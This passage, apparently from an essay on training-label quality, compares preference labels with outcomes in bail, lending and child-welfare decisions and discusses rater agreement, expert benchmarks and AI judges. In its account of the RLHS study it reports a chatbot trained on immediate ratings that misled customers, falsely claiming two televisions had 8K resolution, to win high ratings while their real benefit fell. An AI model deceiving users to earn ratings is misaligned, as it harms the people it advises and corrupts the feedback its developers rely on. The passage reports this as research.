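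Defenders of preferences can answer that the right target is what people would want if they were better informed. *RLHS* (2025) offers a way to approximate this for chatbots that give advice on decisions such as what to buy. The user follows the advice, a model simulates the result, and the user or another evaluator rates the advice only after seeing whether the purchase met the user's needs. The chatbot then gains less from making a product sound better than it is. The person's own judgment remains the standard, but the method depends on a realistic simulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that better information helps when people are mistaken, but argue that it can't resolve every case. Someone who takes up a new way of life may have different values afterwards without being better informed, and a developer would still have to decide which values count.

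Defenders can also ask who gets to define a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, which seems to bring people's preferences back in when the standards are chosen. The two positions still lead to different labels. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Counting their votes makes sense if the goal is to give users what they enjoy, but copyright holders might get a veto if the goal is a standard that everyone affected could accept. Similarly, a developer might give more weight to the people a harmful answer would hurt than to raters who don't notice the harm.

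Another objection is that many preferences did not exist before the rater saw the question. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which people reacted differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. The reply is that a preference formed on the spot can still be real. Someone who chooses A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right, but argue that the same percentage could come from someone who has no opinion or who is responding to the wording or order of the answers. They argue that a model shouldn't learn from those responses as if they expressed values.

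They suggest four signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person actually does, and fits the person's related views. A preference that passes these tests is much more plausible as the target than a single click. It could still be harmful to others, so the tests address the objection about invented preferences but not the one about standards.

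The disagreement matters less for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. They object mainly to extending such rewards to an assistant that helps a person with many parts of life over a long period.

### Taste and fact in the same dataset

A preference label might be the target when raters judge style and a proxy when they judge facts. Real datasets contain both. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 200 comparisons on which raters had disagreed, 100 from each of two datasets. Some raters wanted more detail and others less, and neither preference is a mistake. They also differed on how to organise an answer, and on some requests the choice came down to personal taste.

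Citations can be used to test whether votes track factual support, because a cited source either supports a claim or does not. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on chatbots that search the web. In a statistical model of users' choices, citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Either weight turns an even choice into roughly 57–43. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These votes were therefore a poor proxy for whether the evidence supports an answer.

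Other raters did better. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers to questions about scientific literature and found that users clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. They also preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations overall. People who vote on scientific answers may be more willing or able to check sources, though the sites also differ in their questions and models. A developer therefore can't assume that preference labels from different sites are equally good evidence about facts.

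The same label can combine taste and fact. Suppose a rater's choices add 0.6 to an answer's score for a style they like and 0.4 for being correct. A false answer in the preferred style then beats a correct one in the other style with probability σ(0.6 − 0.4), or about 55%. The 0.6 accurately describes the rater's taste, but the 0.4 gives too little weight to correctness. If the developer kept the 0.6 but replaced the 0.4 with a separate check that added 2 for a correct answer, the false answer would win only about 20% of the time. A single comparison of these two answers can't separate the rater's two numbers, because its outcome depends only on the difference between those numbers.

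Disagreement among raters isn't enough to show that a question is a matter of taste. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task and the raters, and notes that these causes interact. For example, different groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently. Stable choices aren't enough either, because people can hold a false belief as firmly as a taste. Raters who think that muscle turns into fat will keep preferring answers that say so.

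A more direct test is to give raters the missing fact and ask again. If the rater in the wine example switches to B after learning that alcohol disrupts sleep, the first label was a poor guide to the rater's considered judgment. If the rater still prefers A's tone, that part of the choice was taste. Asking about style and accuracy separately would separate the two more clearly from the start. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) recommends letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable when a question has more than one defensible answer, since a forced choice records less information.

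Even on matters of taste, the label is the target only if the developer wants to satisfy the person who made it. A contractor's preference for short answers is a proxy for the preference of a user, who may want more detail. Refusals are a third kind of case, and *Diverging Preferences* found that raters often disagreed about them. Whether a chatbot should answer a dangerous request is a policy question that neither the rater's taste nor a fact about the answer can settle alone. As with the 17-year-old loan applicant, the label can be judged only against a rule that somebody has chosen.

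## What each kind of label can be checked against

A bank can check its loan approvals against whether the borrowers repaid. A single default proves little, because about one in ten people with a 10% risk of default will default. But if 40 of 100 similar borrowers default, the officers were wrong to treat them as safe. The bank can't check refusals this way, because it never sees whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem.

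### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts have the same problem with defendants whom a judge keeps in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial solution for bail decisions, in which a judge either jails a defendant until trial or releases them. Judges were assigned cases almost at random, so they saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others.

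Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit a crime before trial, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The comparison, which researchers call contraction, has four steps:

1. Train a model on other released defendants to predict who will commit a crime.
2. Use it to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk.
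3. Suppose that the court had also jailed the riskiest ten, which leaves 80 released, as many as under the strict judge.
4. Count the crimes committed by those 80 and compare the total with the strict judge's 14.

If seven of the riskiest ten committed crimes, 11 crimes remain, and the model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. Nobody has to guess an outcome, because the model only jails people whom a judge had released. For the same reason, contraction can't test whether the model would be right to release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed.

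Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model made all the decisions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. In another, the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both simulations release some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on estimates of what those people would have done. If judges had jailed them for good reasons that weren't recorded in the file, the estimates are too optimistic.

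Later research suggests that judges seldom have such reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation and found that 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm when they did. The other 10% may have known something useful. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, developed a related method to measure whether an algorithm discriminates in bail decisions when some outcomes are missing.

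A judge could object that preventing crime in general was never the only aim. Someone who cares most about violent crime might release a likely shoplifter and jail a less likely attacker, which would count as a mistake in a model that weights all crimes equally. Kleinberg and colleagues tested two such aims. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The law also narrows the objection, because it requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. But someone has to choose the target before any check, and the data can't show whether a judge was wrong to release a defendant because three children depended on her.

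### Learning from officers who differ

The same differences between decision-makers can help train a model as well as test one. Suppose a strict and a lenient loan officer each receive 100 randomly assigned applicants with identical files. Half the applicants have a 10% risk of default and half have a 30% risk, so 20 in each 100 would default if everyone got a loan. The officers can partly tell the two groups apart. The strict officer approves 60 applicants, of whom 10 default, and the lenient one approves 80, of whom 14 default. A model trained only on the approved loans would learn a default rate of about 17%, lower than the 20% rate for all applicants.

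Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out what random assignment reveals about the true rate. If none of the lenient officer's 20 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate is 14%, and if all of them would have, it is 34%. The strict officer's figures give a range of 10% to 50%. Both officers saw the same mix of people, so the true rate must lie in both ranges:

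highest P(approved and defaulted) ≤ true rate ≤ lowest [P(approved and defaulted) + P(refused)]

where "highest" and "lowest" refer to the officers. In this example the true rate is between 14% and 34%, and without another assumption the data can't narrow it further.

With a stronger assumption, the bank can calculate an exact rate by dividing the extra defaults by the extra approvals:

(14 − 10) / (80 − 60) = 20%

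This is correct if the lenient officer approved 20 percentage points more of both types, for example 100% of the safe applicants instead of 80%, and 60% of the riskier ones instead of 40%. If all the extra approvals had gone to riskier applicants, the formula would have given 30%. In general, the unrecorded information that predicts default must be unrelated to how much the officers differ. Chen and colleagues think this assumption is often implausible.

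They therefore also train models on the ranges of possible default rates. For each kind of applicant, the model learns to make the prediction with the smaller worst possible error, and cases with a clear answer count for more. If the default rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, the model leans towards predicting repayment, because the rate could be up to 20 points below 50% but only up to 10 points above it.

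They tested this on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned one to each loan at random, and hid the outcome of any loan its officer refused. Models trained on ranges predicted repayment better than models trained only on approved loans, and the advantage grew as the officers relied more on information missing from the files. The models trained on ranges also did better than models trained with the exact formula when its assumption was true, perhaps because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate. Real officers may differ from each other in messier ways than simulated ones. The method also fails if the strict officer works in the south of the city and the lenient one in the north, unless the files record every relevant difference between their applicants.

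### Learning from cases on which experts agree

Lenient decision-makers provide no evidence about people whom everybody refuses. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of murder suspects in New Hampshire, who may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants must extrapolate to such people from cases unlike theirs. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts in these cases, which they identify by training a model to predict the experts' decisions. They use the experts' judgment as the label where that model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, and the outcome itself everywhere else.

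They tried this on reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports to investigate. They used only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. The extra labels changed little, because workers dismissed few reports so consistently. They also ran a partly simulated version in which the workers' confident dismissals were always correct. In that version, a model trained only on outcomes rated many of the dismissed reports as risky, an error that a test on investigated reports alone would have missed.

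Usually only one worker assesses each report, so a model may predict a dismissal with 97% confidence because one person on the night shift dismisses every such call. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. They treat a decision as consistent only if it doesn't depend on one or a few people. Their method also more precisely identified a group of children whom workers considered at high risk but a model trained on removals had missed. An investigation can lead to help for a family without the removal of a child, so the workers' judgment contained information missing from the removal data.

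All this assumes that experts who agree are right. The admissions panel at St George's was also consistent, and it discriminated against women and minorities. If every member of a panel rejects the same good applicants, their agreement looks like shared expertise, and those applicants have no results at the school that could show the mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't distinguish shared error from shared expertise. They suggest checking whether the consistent decisions differ across demographic groups, but a difference could reflect either bias or a real difference in risk.

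### Agreement between raters

A preference label can't be compared with a later event, such as a loan default, so developers often check whether another rater would have made the same choice. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early data, with two students judging each pair. They could choose either answer or neither, and the two students made the same choice 59% of the time. Random choices that used each option as often as the students did would have matched about 36% of the time.

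The same students also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The preferences inferred from these scores matched between students 54% of the time, and they matched a student's own direct choice in only 60% of cases. Only about a quarter of the most contested pairs were the same under both methods. A developer who discards "ambiguous" pairs may therefore be discarding pairs that were hard to judge only because of how the question was asked.

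Low agreement among raters can be a sign of carelessness, unclear instructions or real differences in taste, but it doesn't show which is responsible. Even when raters agree closely, they may share an error, such as favoring answers that take the user's side.

### Asking experts

Experts can catch a persuasive falsehood that ordinary raters miss, but they too may disagree with each other on hard questions. For *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

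Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of two colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement over all judgments was no higher after the discussions. It reached 68% only in the 65 comparisons where the researcher also reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark of 92 pairs, keeping only confident judgments in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of these judgments.

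Discussion can correct misreadings, and the filter removes near ties, but removing them also makes the 77% a poor guide to how often experts agree on ordinary comparisons. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Relabelling by experts can reveal mistakes caused by missing knowledge or hasty reading, but not a mistaken belief shared by the whole field.

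### Questions with a known answer

Some tasks allow a developer to check raters against facts. *RLHS* used a simulated shop in which a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. Each has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot can see the full table of features, but the customer has to ask. The customer's real benefit is

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
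- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Someone who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 therefore scores 0.8.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on ratings given straight after the conversation. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average rating rose to 0.97, so it would have looked nearly perfect from the ratings alone, but the customers' average benefit fell to −0.71. In one conversation, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

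Checking labels against a known answer can reveal errors that all raters share, which comparing raters with each other can't do. But the check covers only what the developer wrote into the answer key. The shop's score counts price and one required feature, not whether the chatbot was patient or asked sensible questions. Raters who choose well on questions with an answer key may still choose badly on a question about a friendship or a moral problem.

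### Judging after the consequences are known

In the hindsight version of the same experiment, the customer rated the chatbot only after learning whether the product met the requirement. Training on these ratings produced a lower average rating of 0.41 but a positive average benefit of 0.18.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, took the place of people throughout the training. It played the customer, simulated the consequences and chose between chatbots in 11,000 comparisons for each task. The researchers argue that an imperfect simulation can still help as long as it doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer. The chatbot can raise a customer's hopes about a television, but it can't change the resolution given in the simulation afterward. When Llama 2 7B simulated the consequences itself, less accurately, the benefit was still positive at 0.12.

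How far ahead the evaluator sees also matters. The researchers prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value they perceive between two options is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof concerns consequences the evaluator sees too late or not at all, such as a television that breaks after a year. It doesn't protect against a simulation that gets them wrong. If the simulating model believes that expensive televisions never break, the chatbot may learn to recommend expensive ones.

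The researchers also tested chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who played customers in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
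| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart by first impressions, but after learning the result, they rated one more than a full point lower. Ratings made in hindsight can therefore reveal advice that sounds good but turns out badly, even when it fooled every rater at first. But this was a game with one clear requirement, and no one actually bought a television. The consequences of career advice may take decades to appear and depend on much besides the advice.

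Hindsight ratings also have a gap. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they never found out if the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product.

### AI judges as a check or a replacement

An AI judge can compare far more answers than a group of experts could, and the experts' choices in *TASTE* can be used to measure how good such a judge is on hard comparisons. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. The other 18 did no better than chance, within the margin of error. With 92 pairs, a judge that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%.

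More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. But the models had identifiable biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but this test covered only 18 pairs. Showing the models examples of experts' choices helped only some of them. The models' written justifications suggest that they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

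A judge that picks the right answer only 60% of the time, whether or not the label is correct, is of little use for finding bad labels. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong, the judge will dispute 12 of the wrong labels and 32 of the correct ones. Only 27% of the disputed labels are wrong, not much more than the 20% a developer would find by picking labels at random.

Using several AI judges may not be much better than using one. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than people did, and the researchers consider this a possible sign of shared bias. As with the admissions panel, a developer can't treat the models' agreement as proof that their labels are accurate.

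Using an AI judge to replace raters is riskier, because a language model trained on its verdicts will learn to exploit whatever the judge overrates. Before training, developers can compare the judge's verdicts with experts' choices and answer keys, and check whether the verdicts change when the order of the options is swapped. But a good result on easy questions doesn't justify using the judge on hard ones, and *TASTE* covers only one kind of hard question. It is also unclear how much better a judge could do on questions where experts barely agree with each other.

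### Refused applicants and unwritten answers

Preference data has a gap much like the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Raters compare only answers that a model produced, so the reward model has to extrapolate to any others. If no model ever answers a medical question by first asking about the patient's other medicines, no label will show that raters would have preferred this.

The developer can fill such a gap much more cheaply than a bank can. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to each of 1,000 people it would normally refuse, 30% of them default, and each default costs half the loan. The bank loses $1.5 million, less the interest from those who repay, and may wait years for the results. If a developer generates 1,000 new pairs of answers and a rater spends five minutes on each, the rating takes about 83 hours. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Meta's researchers paid for Community Alignment,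 that costs $2,300 to $7,500. The comparisons in *RLHS* didn't require human raters.

Experiments with granting loans or releasing defendants can also hurt people. A borrower who defaults may end up in worse trouble than before, and a defendant released as a test may attack someone. A bad answer written for raters need not reach any user. The developer can also have ten people judge the same answer, then change one sentence and ask them again, whereas a bank can't both grant and refuse the same loan to see what happens.

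Someone has to think of any answer missing from the comparisons or prompt a model to vary its responses, since models otherwise tend to write similar ones. A new comparison costs less than a loan to a refused applicant, but it shows only which answer a rater prefers, while the loan shows whether the applicant repays. If raters favour agreement with the user, another thousand comparisons will show the same preference.
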